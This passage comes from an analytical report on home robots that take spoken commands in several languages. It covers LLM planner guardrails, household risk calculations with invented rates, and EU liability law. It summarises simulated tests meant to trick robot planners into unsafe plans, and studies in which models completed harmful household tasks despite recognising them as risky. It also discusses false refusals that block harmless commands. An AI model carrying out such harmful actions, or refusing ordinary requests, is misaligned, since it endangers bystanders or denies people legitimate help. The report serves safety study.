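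They built 15 pairs of cases, each with one command and two machine states that called for opposite answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it allowed the safe case and refused the dangerous one. With the command alone, the two cases look identical, so a model that always gives the same answer must get one of them wrong. Two of the four language models did just that, one allowing everything and the other refusing everything. Adding the safety rules didn't help, because the models still had no information about the machine. The table shows what happened when they received its state as well:

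| Model | Pairs correct with rules only | Pairs correct with rules and state |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Llama Guard 3, which receives only text, flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

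An ordinary program that applied the rules directly got every pair right, but the same rules had defined the correct answers. The state descriptions were also complete and current, while a home robot using a camera could easily misidentify a dishcloth as part of the stove. Still, the experiment shows that some dangers are not expressed in a command's words, so better translation cannot reveal them.

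### Checking the plan against the surroundings

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed for robots with a language-model planner, uses information about the surroundings. It works in two steps:

1. A language model receives the maker's safety rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of nearby people and objects. From these it writes specific constraints, such as keeping out of a particular area.
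2. A program checks the planner's steps against the constraints. If the plan would break one, the program substitutes a safe plan.

In RoboGuard, the model that writes the constraints never receives the user's words. In simulated tests designed to trick the planner, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92% to under 3%, while safe tasks continued to work. Each check needs one extra language model call, which uses about 4,300 tokens. Step-by-step reasoning was worth the extra computation, because unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one test without it.

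For a multilingual family, the main advantage of this check is that it could also catch errors from earlier steps. Suppose the recogniser drops the grandmother's "No" and the planner decides to light the burner. RoboGuard could still block the plan, whatever language she spoke, if the map includes the dishcloth and a rule covers fire.

However, keeping the user's words away from the check can also hide danger. If the grandmother smells gas, her warning may be the only evidence, and RoboGuard would not receive it. RoboGuard also cannot detect a safe plan that nobody asked for, such as putting the bowl on the wrong plate, and it depends on an accurate map. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot that moved around and inspected things, so they did not have to map household objects such as hot pans and dishcloths.

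CommandSwarm uses a simpler restriction, a fixed list of permitted actions (a whitelist). The system translates a spoken command, runs a safety classifier on it, and then has a language model write a plan for a simulated group of robots. A program rejects any plan that contains an action not on the list. After the model received extra training, 72% of its plans passed this check when the prompt contained no examples, and 98% when it contained two.

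The whitelist works the same way for every language because it applies to the finished plan. But a mistranslation can produce a plan made entirely of permitted actions. If a home robot's list includes turning a stove knob, the whitelist allows that action even when it could start a fire. Majeed and Majid didn't test the safety classifier separately, so their results don't show how many dangerous commands it would catch.

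### Asking when a command is unclear

A robot can also ask the speaker a question before it plans anything. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, added a stage that decides whether to execute a command, clarify it or reject it. A language model compares the command with a map of the home and gives three scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the command is ambiguous, mentions something that isn't there or contradicts the map. The overall risk is:

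risk = 0.30 × ambiguity + 0.40 × missing object + 0.30 × contradiction

The robot carries out a command if the risk is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if the risk is higher, and rejects the command if the risk exceeds 0.70. A high score on one measure can override the total. For example, a missing-object score of 0.9 with zeros elsewhere gives a risk of only 0.36, but the robot rejects the command because the target almost certainly doesn't exist.

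They tested this on 206 instructions in one simulated flat, against planners that used the same language model without the risk stage:

| Result | Simple planner | Planner with map tools | With risk stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous commands clarified | 78.0% | 58.5% | 87.8% |
| Commands with missing objects rejected | 67.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Contradictory commands rejected | 86.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
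| Multi-step plans completely correct | 80.3% | 65.6% | 42.6% |
| All decisions correct | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The risk stage was better at recognising ambiguity and contradictions, but it was no better overall. It also wrongly questioned or rejected 28% of the valid multi-step commands. A family might accept that error rate for a few risky jobs, but would be unlikely to accept it for routine requests such as clearing the table.

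Language matters more here than in RoboGuard, because the model that scores the risk reads the command itself. If the map labels an object "stove" and the grandmother calls it "estufa", a weak multilingual model could find no match and reject the order. In a multilingual home, an object may often seem to be missing because the model doesn't recognise the word, so it would be better for the robot to ask than to reject the order. Wrongly accepting an order is harder to prevent. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "Don't turn on the stove", the remaining order is clear, mentions a real object and agrees with the map, so the robot would have no reason to ask.

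### Limits on movement

Limits on speed, force, heat and reach do not depend on language, because they apply to whatever the robot does. Safety standards for robots contain such limits, and a maker can test them without spoken commands. For example, a robot could keep its hand away from any surface above a certain temperature, or stop its arm whenever a person comes within reach.

These limits do little to stop gentle actions such as turning a stove knob. Stricter limits also prevent some useful work, since a robot that isn't allowed to touch anything hot can't cook.

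Some limits depend on what the family wants. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system for wheeled robots that lets people set these limits by speaking or typing ordinary instructions, such as "do not go under tables" or "move slowly near the crib". A language model turns each instruction into a short record of the type of rule, the object, a minimum distance and maximum speeds. The robot's camera then locates the object.

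At every control step, the controller simulates possible movements over the next few moments. It calculates how close each one would come to breaking a rule:

safety margin = the smallest distance from any limit during the simulated movement

If the planned movement leaves enough margin, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, one version of the controller switches to the safest movement it has found, while another looks for a safe movement close to the original plan. Feng and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because the controller samples only some of the possible movements and looks a short way ahead. A wheeled robot can usually brake in time, but an arm holding a full pan may have no equally safe way to stop.

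Language matters only when the model turns the instruction into a record. After that, the rule applies to later commands in any language, which is useful for prohibitions. The family could check a lasting rule once, in whichever language they read best, instead of relying on the robot to understand every warning. But the records cover only where the robot goes and how fast it moves. "Don't turn on the stove" would need a new type of rule, and the system would still have to detect the "don't".

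### Reading the plan back and saying "stop"

A robot can read its plan back to the speaker before it moves. If the grandmother says "No prendas la stove" and the robot answers in Spanish, "I am going to turn on the stove", she can correct it even though the recogniser, the filter and the planner have all missed the mistake. This is one of the few safeguards that can catch a lost "no" when nothing else in the room points to the error. It works only if the robot uses a language she understands, so an English plan on a screen would not help her much.

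*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that shows its plan to the user for approval. In one demonstration, the user asked it to swap two actions, and it produced a new plan before moving. Approving plans takes time, and people who approve twenty a day may stop reading them. A robot's maker could ask for approval only before actions that involve heat, blades, hot liquids or medicines.

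The same arm stops when someone says "stop" and resumes when someone says "okay". A stop command skips the planner, so the robot doesn't have to interpret a whole sentence. It still has to recognise the word, and this arm uses the same speech recogniser for "stop" as for everything else.

The evidence that a spoken stop word works is very thin. Three people each read 30 commands in English, and each said "stop" once. The recogniser got all three stops right, but a stop word that failed 63% of the time would still pass three tests in a row about once in twenty attempts, so the experiment cannot rule out a failure rate that high. None of the recognition tests covered another language.

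In a separate measurement, the arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to stop after the spoken command. A home robot with the same delay, walking at the 1.4 metres per second 1X lists for NEO, would travel almost two metres before stopping.

Many people who speak little English know the word "stop", but in a panic they may well shout in their first language. Spanish speakers often add a vowel before "st", so even the English word could come out as "estop". Adding translations to the list of stop commands creates other problems. "¡Para!" means "stop!" in Spanish, but "para" also means "for", so a robot that halted at every "para" would also halt when asked to bring "agua para la abuela" (water for grandma).

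A family could choose one unusual word as a stop command and record everyone saying it, including when they shout. The detector would then only need to recognise the sound of that word, whatever language the family speaks. Visitors wouldn't know the word, so the robot would also need a large physical stop button or a simple stop gesture. Stopping isn't always safe, since a robot that freezes after lighting a burner leaves it burning.

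### Three policies for an uncovered language

A maker has to decide what its robot should do when someone speaks a language that the filter doesn't cover. It can refuse the command, accept it but permit fewer actions, or treat it like English. The table shows what each policy would mean for some constructed orders, assuming that the planner understands them:

| Order | Refuse | Permit fewer actions | Treat like English |
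|---|---|---|---|
| Bring me a towel | Refused | Done | Done |
| Turn off the stove | Refused | Done | Done |
| Fry the onions | Refused | Refused | Done |
| Put the hot soup beside the toddler | Refused | Refused | Done if the filter misses the danger |

The best argument for refusing commands in a poorly covered language is that the guard may miss a large share of dangerous requests, and the maker doesn't know how large. Refusal is also easy to explain and test. It makes most sense for a robot that has no check on its plan or surroundings. But a grandmother who speaks only that language couldn't use the robot, even to turn off the stove in an emergency. A maker that chose this policy would need to exempt orders to stop or switch something off, and the robot would have to understand those orders in that language.

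Physical limits and a whitelist of permitted actions keep working when the language filter fails. Given a command in a poorly covered language, the robot could still fetch light objects and switch off the stove, but not turn it on or carry hot liquids. Some family members would get a less useful robot than others because of the language they speak. Designers also need to choose the permitted actions carefully, since switching off a freezer or a medical device can do harm.

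Treating the language like English gives everyone the same service, and some evidence supports doing so with the strongest models. Translation hardly affected the most capable agent guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, and Nwankwo and colleagues' planner worked well in most languages. But both tests used written requests, and neither involved a robot handling hot or sharp objects. Llama Guard 3's results outside English show that this policy could go badly with a weaker guard.

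No published study appears to compare the three policies in homes. On present evidence, permitting fewer actions looks like the most sensible default for a robot that can check its plan. The maker could add riskier actions one at a time as tests in that language show the robot handles them safely.

All three policies require the robot to detect when a command falls outside its coverage, and a list of supported languages isn't enough for that. A filter may cover Spanish and English separately without having been tested on a mixture such as "No prendas la stove". A recogniser that gives each recording one label would probably label it Spanish, and the robot would apply its full permissions. The maker would do better to treat each mixture as uncovered until it has been tested, and to have the robot allow fewer actions whenever it can't reliably identify the language.

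## Who in the household bears the remaining physical risk?

Any policy a maker adopts for languages the safety filter does not cover leaves some residual risk, which is the chance and severity of injury after every safeguard has acted. This risk often falls on someone other than the person the robot misunderstood. Small children and older relatives are probably the most exposed, because they tend to be at home while the robot works and a minor accident can injure them badly.

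### Buyer, speaker, bystander and stopper

Four roles matter here:

- The buyer chooses the robot and its language and safety settings.
- The speaker gives the order.
- The person nearby is close enough for the result to hurt them.
- The person who can stop the robot knows the stop word or can reach the button, and notices the danger in time.

An adult who lives alone fills all four roles, but in the example family they are spread across three generations. Suppose the father bought the robot, set it to English and then went to work across town with the only phone that controls it. The grandmother calls out "No prendas la stove" ("Don't turn on the stove"), but the recogniser drops the "No" and the robot turns the stove on. A dishcloth catches fire and slides to the floor, burning a toddler, and nobody at home can stop the robot.

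The European Commission's product-safety guidance, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), counts people near a product as consumers even if they aren't using it, and gives the example of a chainsaw splinter that hits a bystander in the eye. It adds that adults who are not usually vulnerable can become so when the warnings are in a language they don't understand, which would apply to a grandmother who can't read her robot's English manual.

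Household machines can injure people other than the operator, as lawn mowers do. In *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*, Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues (2023) gathered accounts of 140 injured children, mostly from parents. Of these children, 69% were bystanders and 24% were passengers. In almost half of the cases, the father or stepfather was driving. The study covered only children, who seldom drive mowers, so it provides little evidence about how often operators injure themselves. But it does show that an adult who knows the machine well can still hurt a child nearby.

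### A formula for one person's risk

Expected harm is the average amount of injury a person would suffer over many similar years. A simple formula for one person is:

expected harm = sum over all speakers of (commands × hazardous share × miss rate × chance the robot carries the command out × chance the person is within reach × severity)

We call a command hazardous if carrying it out in that room could hurt someone, even if the words sound harmless. Severity is the average number of days of normal life a person loses each time they are within the robot's reach, counting the times when nothing happens as zero.

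The table shows the remaining physical risk to the toddler. Every rate in it is invented. The grandmother looks after the toddler by day and speaks mostly Spanish to the robot, while the father gives it commands in English, usually after the toddler has gone to bed.

| | Grandmother | Father |
|---|---|---|
| Commands a year | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Hazardous share | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Filter's miss rate | 40% | 10% |
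| Chance the robot carries it out | 50% | 80% |
| Chance the toddler is within reach | 30% | 10% |
| Severity, in days lost | 2 | 2 |
| Expected harm to the toddler, in days a year | 0.600 | 0.032 |

The remaining risk totals 0.632 days a year, and about 95% of it comes from the grandmother's commands. She talks to the robot more often than the father does, the filter works less well in her language, and the toddler is usually with her. She is no more careless than the father, since the same share of each person's commands is hazardous.

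The EU assesses dangerous products in a similar way. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), national authorities describe in up to five steps how a hazard leads to an injury and multiply the probabilities of the steps. They then combine the result with a severity level, from 1 (first aid is enough) to 4 (could be fatal). These levels are only a ranking, and a level 4 injury is far more than twice as bad as a level 2, so the table measures severity in days instead.

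The regulation uses the highest risk among a product's scenarios rather than the sum of their risks. The 2019 guidance explains that an assessor could think up hundreds of scenarios, so a sum would depend mostly on the assessor's imagination. Adding risks across speakers is more reasonable here because a family has a short, fixed list of speakers.

### Changing one rate at a time

The 2019 guidance recommends trying a lower and a higher value for each uncertain number. Starting from 0.632 days, single changes have these effects on the toddler:

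| Change | Expected harm, in days a year |
|---|---|
| Filter's miss rate for the grandmother falls from 40% to 10% | 0.182 |
| Filter's miss rate for the father falls from 10% to zero | 0.600 |
| Robot carries out 80% of the grandmother's commands, up from 50% | 0.992 |
| Toddler is within reach for 5% of the grandmother's commands, down from 30% | 0.132 |

A perfect English filter would barely reduce the risk to the toddler. Improving the robot's Spanish without improving the filter would raise that risk by more than half. Keeping the toddler away from the robot, for example with a stair gate across the kitchen door, reduces the risk most and works regardless of the language of the command.

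Objects a robot leaves within people's reach can also pose a risk after it has gone. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid in a kindergarten that puts a can 2 centimetres from the edge of a table. Later, a child runs past, bumps the table and knocks the can off. The proposed rule is to leave 10 centimetres between the object and the edge to allow for unpredictable movements.

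### How often would a robot carry out a hazardous command?

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 91 simulated household scenes where completing the order would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. Twelve general-purpose vision-language models controlled a robot arm. Across all twelve, the models refused in 27.3% of runs, failed in 35.3% and caused harm in 37.4%. There was no separate filter, so the harm figure combines the miss rate with the chance that the robot carries out the command. The equivalent figures in the invented example are 20% (40% × 50%) for the grandmother and 8% for the father, so the example's rates are not especially pessimistic.

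When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve models classified it as risky more than 87% of the time. GPT-6 Luna classified 95.6% of the instructions as risky but caused harm in 63.4% of runs.

Poisoning scenes, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, had the highest harm rate, at 61.1%. The models hurt a baby about as often as they hurt a hand, a kitten or a puppy, at rates between 31.8% and 38.7%.

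Chang and colleagues also tested VLAs, which caused less harm mostly because they could not do the tasks. After extra training on harmless demonstrations, π0.5's harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%, much like the row above in which the robot gets better at following the grandmother. All the commands were in English. Severity is the least certain number in the formula because the simulator detected dangerous arrangements, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, rather than injuries. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) warns against treating even measured force, temperature or spillage as direct evidence about human injury.

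### Harmless commands that become dangerous movements

The grandmother's "No prendas la stove" doesn't appear in the calculation so far, because it is a harmless command. Wrong movements need their own term:

extra harm = sum over all speakers of (harmless commands × chance of a dangerous wrong movement × chance the person is within reach × severity)

This term has no miss rate, because a filter that labels a harmless command safe is correct. If the robot turns one in 2,000 of the grandmother's harmless commands into a dangerous movement, and one in 10,000 of the father's (these rates are also invented), the extra harm to the toddler is about 1.50 days a year from her commands and 0.04 from his. Together, that is more than twice the harm from hazardous commands, and it raises the total to about 2.17 days a year.

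Harmless commands outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to one in this example, so even a rare error in handling harmless commands can add substantial risk. For the grandmother, the two terms are equal when about one harmless command in 5,000 goes dangerously wrong. If the real rate is higher, a maker would protect the toddler more by preventing misunderstandings than by catching dangerous requests.

### Why multiplying average rates can mislead

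The formula treats its rates as independent, but, as with the robot's own stages, they probably aren't. A crying toddler makes the kitchen noisier, so the recogniser may garble the word that would have alerted the filter. Suppose the filter misses 60% of the grandmother's hazardous commands when the toddler is nearby and about 31% at other times. The filter's average miss rate for these commands is still 40%, but their expected harm is 0.90 days instead of 0.60.

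Errors can also offset each other. If the filter misses a command because it doesn't recognize a Spanish word, the robot may not recognize it either. If the robot carried out only 20% of the commands the filter missed, the harm would be 0.24 days. A maker can avoid the problem by measuring each rate only on the commands that got through the previous stage, in the conditions in which the family speaks.

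### Who is at home, and in which language?

Retired relatives, small children and paid carers probably spend the most weekday hours near a home robot. Many of them speak a minority language. In the United States, 74.2 million people spoke a language other than English at home in 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*. The Migration Policy Institute's *State Immigration Data Profiles* break down English ability by age, using 2022 census data:

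| Age | Speak another language at home | Of these, speak English less than "very well" |
|---|---|---|
| 5–17 | 11.6 million | 22% |
| 18–64 | 48.7 million | 39% |
| 65 and over | 8.9 million | 56% |

Among Spanish speakers aged 65 and over, 58% have limited English. Older people are more likely to have limited English only within families that speak another language. In the whole population, they are slightly less likely to have it than working-age adults (8.7% against 9.3%), because most older Americans speak only English. The figures are self-reported, and someone who speaks English "well" counts as limited but could surely say "turn off the stove".

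The greatest risk falls on people who speak little English and whose own language the technology handles badly, such as some older Yoruba speakers. The two problems don't always occur together. About 40% of Spanish speakers have limited English, but recognisers and filters handle Spanish fairly well. Recognisers do very badly with Yoruba, but only 20% of people who speak Yoruba or another West African language at home have limited English, so most could switch to English.

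Justice in Aging, a US advocacy group, notes that adult children often sponsor parents who immigrate late in life. In such families the adult child may well buy the robot and choose its settings, while the parent bears any physical risk that remains.

Paid carers are harder to count. The share of US noncitizens with limited English is 56%, but most noncitizens don't work in private homes, so the figure is only a rough guide. LTC News, a trade site on long-term care, reports that carers with limited English may struggle to follow detailed care instructions. Such a carer may not know the robot's stop word, even though they may spend more time with it than anyone else in the household.

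### What injury records show

US emergency departments treated 15.1 million people for injuries involving consumer products in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*. About 3.1 million of the injuries involved stairs, ramps, landings or floors, with the highest rates among people aged 65 or older and children under five. The products did not always cause the injuries, but a robot could hurt people in these age groups with a mistake that involves little force, such as leaving a bucket on the stairs or dripping water on a tiled floor. Young children are also slow to pull away from heat because, according to the 2019 EU guidance, they notice a hot surface only after about eight seconds.

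There are far fewer records of injuries from home robots themselves. The nearest evidence concerns robotic lawn mowers and animals. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* reports that some but not all models damaged hedgehog carcasses. With one exception, the mowers had to touch a carcass to detect it. The results varied enough that the researchers recommend 50 trials for each model.

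An injury-free record so far would prove little, because so few homes have robots. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in August that one maker had robots in more than 500 paying households. If 500 homes used a robot for a year without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 170 homes a year. The EU guidance likewise says that assessors should not presume a low risk from a lack of recorded accidents.

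### The burden of false refusals

False refusals also affect some household members more than others. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 10% of the grandmother's harmless commands and 2% of the father's. She would get about 500 refusals a year and he would get 40. If each one took a minute, she would lose more than eight hours a year.

The time may matter less than what people do next. *Bilingual by default* (2022) describes voice assistants as monolingual by default and discusses the difficulty of talking to them in a second language. Researchers have published little on how multilingual people respond, and *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly covered well-resourced languages. The likely responses to repeated refusals are therefore a matter of reasoning, and each would change the risk:

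- The grandmother gives up. The formula counts this as an improvement, because the robot receives fewer commands, but it leaves out the hot pan that she now carries past the toddler herself.
- She switches to English. The filter may work better, but recognisers make more errors with people who are still learning a language, and she may not know the word for what she wants.
- She asks a grandchild to speak for her. The census figures make this plausible, since most bilingual children speak English very well. The child then has to stand near the robot to be heard.

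A robot that mixes languages clumsily when it answers could also put people off. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork", which uses the feminine article although the Spanish word for fork is masculine.

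### The cost of withholding the robot

The strongest objection to restricting a robot by language is that the robot may also prevent injuries. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brian Marquis, who has dementia, and Brenda Marquis, who uses a motorised wheelchair and cares for him. The couple had trouble finding enough home care, and a wheeled robot now prompts Brian to eat, drink water and exercise. A similar couple who spoke only Vietnamese would go without that help if the maker refused to support their language.

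The robot asks him whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no. Supporting a few fixed questions and two answers in another language is far easier than understanding free speech in a kitchen. Reminders also carry little physical risk, so withholding the robot entirely would give up some of its safest uses.

The argument is weaker for physical work. Developers told Xinhua that robots cannot yet look after disabled older people, and mainly monitor them, give them reminders and call for help after a fall. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes safe close contact with vulnerable users, such as handing them things, as an open problem. ABC News notes that a humanoid can also fall on someone who cannot move out of the way.

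The benefits also depend on language. If the grandmother falls and calls out "Me caí" (I fell), a robot that understands only English may not call anyone. According to a commentary in People's Daily Overseas Edition (2026), the industry should decide in advance who is responsible for failures such as missed falls and delayed calls for help.

The people who benefit may also be different from the people at risk. Suppose the robot saves the grandmother 1.5 days of injury a year by carrying pans and fetching things from high shelves, while the toddler bears the 2.17 days calculated above. The household as a whole is worse off. If better Spanish support halved the toddler's share to about 1.1 days, the household would be better off, but the toddler would still bear that injury for the grandmother's benefit.

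## Who is legally responsible when a misunderstood command injures someone?

In the European Union, the maker will usually have to pay if a court finds that the robot was defective. The maker can also be liable under American law, but the injured person often has to prove more. No court appears to have decided whether handling one language worse than another makes a robot defective.

Suppose the Spanish-English family lives in Dublin and has a new robot, which its maker advertised as understanding both languages. A neighbour is visiting. The grandmother notices that the kettle's lid is loose and says, "No muevas la kettle" (don't move the kettle). The recogniser drops the "No", the robot lifts the kettle, and boiling water scalds the neighbour, who did not buy the robot, speak to it or know how to stop it.

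### Which EU law applies, and from when?

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. The Directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, including a neighbour who has no contract with the manufacturer.

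The consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products marketed "after 8 December 2026". The original text said after 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date. A robot that reached the market earlier normally stays under the 1985 rules.

An update could bring an older robot under the new rules. If an update changes the robot's performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and increases the risk, the robot legally counts as newly marketed on the day of the update. Adding Spanish to an English-only robot might qualify, though a maker that had planned for Spanish from the start would argue that it had foreseen the change.

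EU directives work mainly through national laws, and not every country is ready. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers writing for an audience that defends companies, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Ireland had taken first steps but published no draft, and Spain had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that on 4 December Austria still had no government bill before parliament.

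If Ireland is late in passing a law to implement the directive, the neighbour's case would be harder. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so the court would apply Ireland's existing product liability act and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. The neighbour might also have a claim against the Irish state for the delay.

### Which companies could have to pay?

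The neighbour can sue the company that built the robot and the maker of any defective component that made the robot unsafe. The Directive lists voice-assistant services that control products as an example of a component, so a cloud speech recogniser would count if the robot maker had built it in or agreed to its use. If both companies are liable, the neighbour can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves.

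The developers of some of a robot's software may not be liable for it, because the Directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity. If a robot maker builds a speech recogniser of this kind into its product, the robot maker is liable for the recogniser's defects.

A robot maker can agree by contract not to recover compensation costs from a small firm that supplies its guard model. The injured neighbour could still sue the small firm, because the contract binds only the two companies.

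If a home robot comes from outside the EU, as many do, the importer and the maker's authorised representative in the EU are liable along with the maker. A shop becomes liable only if no such company can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked by the injured person.

### Is weak protection in one language a defect?

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, given how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and what its intended users need.

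The neighbour has a good argument if the maker advertised Spanish, because Spanish speakers are then among the intended users. People who buy a robot for two languages will predictably mix them, so the maker could hardly claim that it had offered Spanish and English but not mixed commands such as "No muevas la kettle". The maker could reply that nobody can expect a recogniser to make no mistakes. It could also point out that, under the Directive, the existence of a better product does not by itself make another product defective. By analogy, a lower error rate in English would not by itself prove that the Spanish version was defective.

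Legal responsibility is less clear if the maker advertised only English. A notice in the box would not by itself rule out the maker's liability, because under the Directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes lawful and readily predictable behaviour, such as a grandmother speaking her own language to a robot in her kitchen. But the public may not expect a robot to understand a language that its maker never offered.

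The neighbour's best reply would be that the public expects a robot to respond safely when it can't understand a command. Under the Directive, a product that relies on the internet can be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails, although its maker is not liable for the internet service itself. Similarly, a court could accept that the robot need not understand Yoruba but still find it defective for moving boiling water after a command it could not reliably interpret. No court has yet tested this argument.

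A safety filter may face a stricter test. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. If a company sells a guard model meant to stop dangerous commands, any failure to stop them in Spanish would count against the product. But in the kettle case the filter received an order that looked harmless, so a claim about the recogniser or the robot's overall design would be stronger.

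The Directive covers only safety, so if the robot ignores Spanish orders and nobody gets hurt, the family would have to rely on the law of sales. Discrimination alone does not give a claim under the Directive either. The grandmother in the earlier example, who gets 500 false refusals a year, would have a claim under it only if one of them led to an injury or other covered damage.

### How would the neighbour prove it?

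The neighbour has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. This would be hard for someone who saw only a robot picking up a kettle, so if the claim is plausible, the Directive lets the court order the maker to disclose the evidence it has, such as audio logs and error rates for mixed speech. The maker may also have to organise this material in a form the court can easily understand.

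A court must also presume a defect in several situations, although the maker can then try to disprove it:

| Situation | What the neighbour must show | How it might apply to the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The maker keeps its test results for Spanish secret |
| Broken safety rule | The robot broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The law required an operating log and the robot kept none |
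| Obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The arm jerks and throws water across the room |
| Excessive difficulty | Technical complexity makes proof too hard, and a defect is likely | Nobody can trace the error through the recogniser |

The excessive-difficulty rule probably fits best. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the neighbour would not have to explain how the recogniser works. The maker would dispute an "obvious malfunction" because the arm moved smoothly and followed the transcript. Lanphear and colleagues point out that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. It is unclear whether EU law allows this, because the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own.

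Error rates could help to show that the weaker language caused the accident. If English is a fair standard of comparison, then:

share of errors due to the weaker language = 1 − (error rate in English ÷ error rate in mixed speech)

Suppose the recogniser misses the "no" in 1% of English prohibitions and 4% of mixed-language ones (both figures are invented). The share of mixed-language accidents due to its weaker performance in mixed speech is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%, so that weakness probably caused the injury. If the English rate were 3%, the share would be only 25%, and most such accidents would have happened in English too. The neighbour would then do better to argue that the robot should never move boiling water without checking the order, in any language.

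The evidence may not exist. The maker's duty to disclose covers only evidence it has, and many families would prefer a robot that deletes recordings of their kitchen. A maker that stores nothing could therefore be harder to sue than one that keeps records, unless another law requires a log.

### Which defences remain?

A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence does not work for defects in software or updates that the maker still controls. For example, it does not protect a maker whose update made the robot worse at understanding Spanish, even if the robot was safe when it was sold.

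The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew. This defence looks weak for the kettle because many published tests show that recognisers lose words in mixed speech. Finland does not allow the defence, while Germany is keeping it, according to Lanphear and colleagues.

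A component maker has a separate defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions. For example, a speech company could argue that its recogniser handles both languages well but the robot maker locked it to English.

Under the Directive, mistakes by other people, such as the father choosing the wrong language setting or the grandmother mumbling, do not reduce what the maker owes the neighbour. But a court can reduce the payment if the injured person was at fault. For example, the father might receive less if he had ignored an update that fixed the problem and then burned himself.

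The maker also can't use its contract terms to limit its liability to an injured person. A clause such as "speak only standard Spanish to the robot" would not defeat the neighbour's claim, though a court could consider it as part of the instructions.

The neighbour normally has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. They must also generally sue within ten years of the robot going on the market. Compensation for pain and scarring depends on national law, so the same scald could lead to different awards in Ireland and Spain.

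The Directive leaves ordinary negligence claims in place. If a remote operator was steering the robot and carelessly ignored the grandmother, the neighbour could also sue the operator's employer under national law. The neighbour could sue the father too, but would have to show he was careless.

### Safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt

Other EU laws regulate how makers design and sell robots. They matter to the neighbour because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect. Several of their dates have moved:

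| Rules | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Corrected from 14 January |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed in 2026 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Moved from the AI Act into machinery law |

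The Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the January date, while the summary of the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* still shows the old one.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), may not cover a home robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance. A humanoid that cooks, carries medicines and helps someone out of a chair is harder to classify, and its maker might prefer whichever category has fewer requirements.

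The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including accuracy and record-keeping. In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of these duties and changed the law so that they no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until those apply, the neighbour probably can't cite a specific AI rule on how accurately a kitchen robot must understand Spanish.

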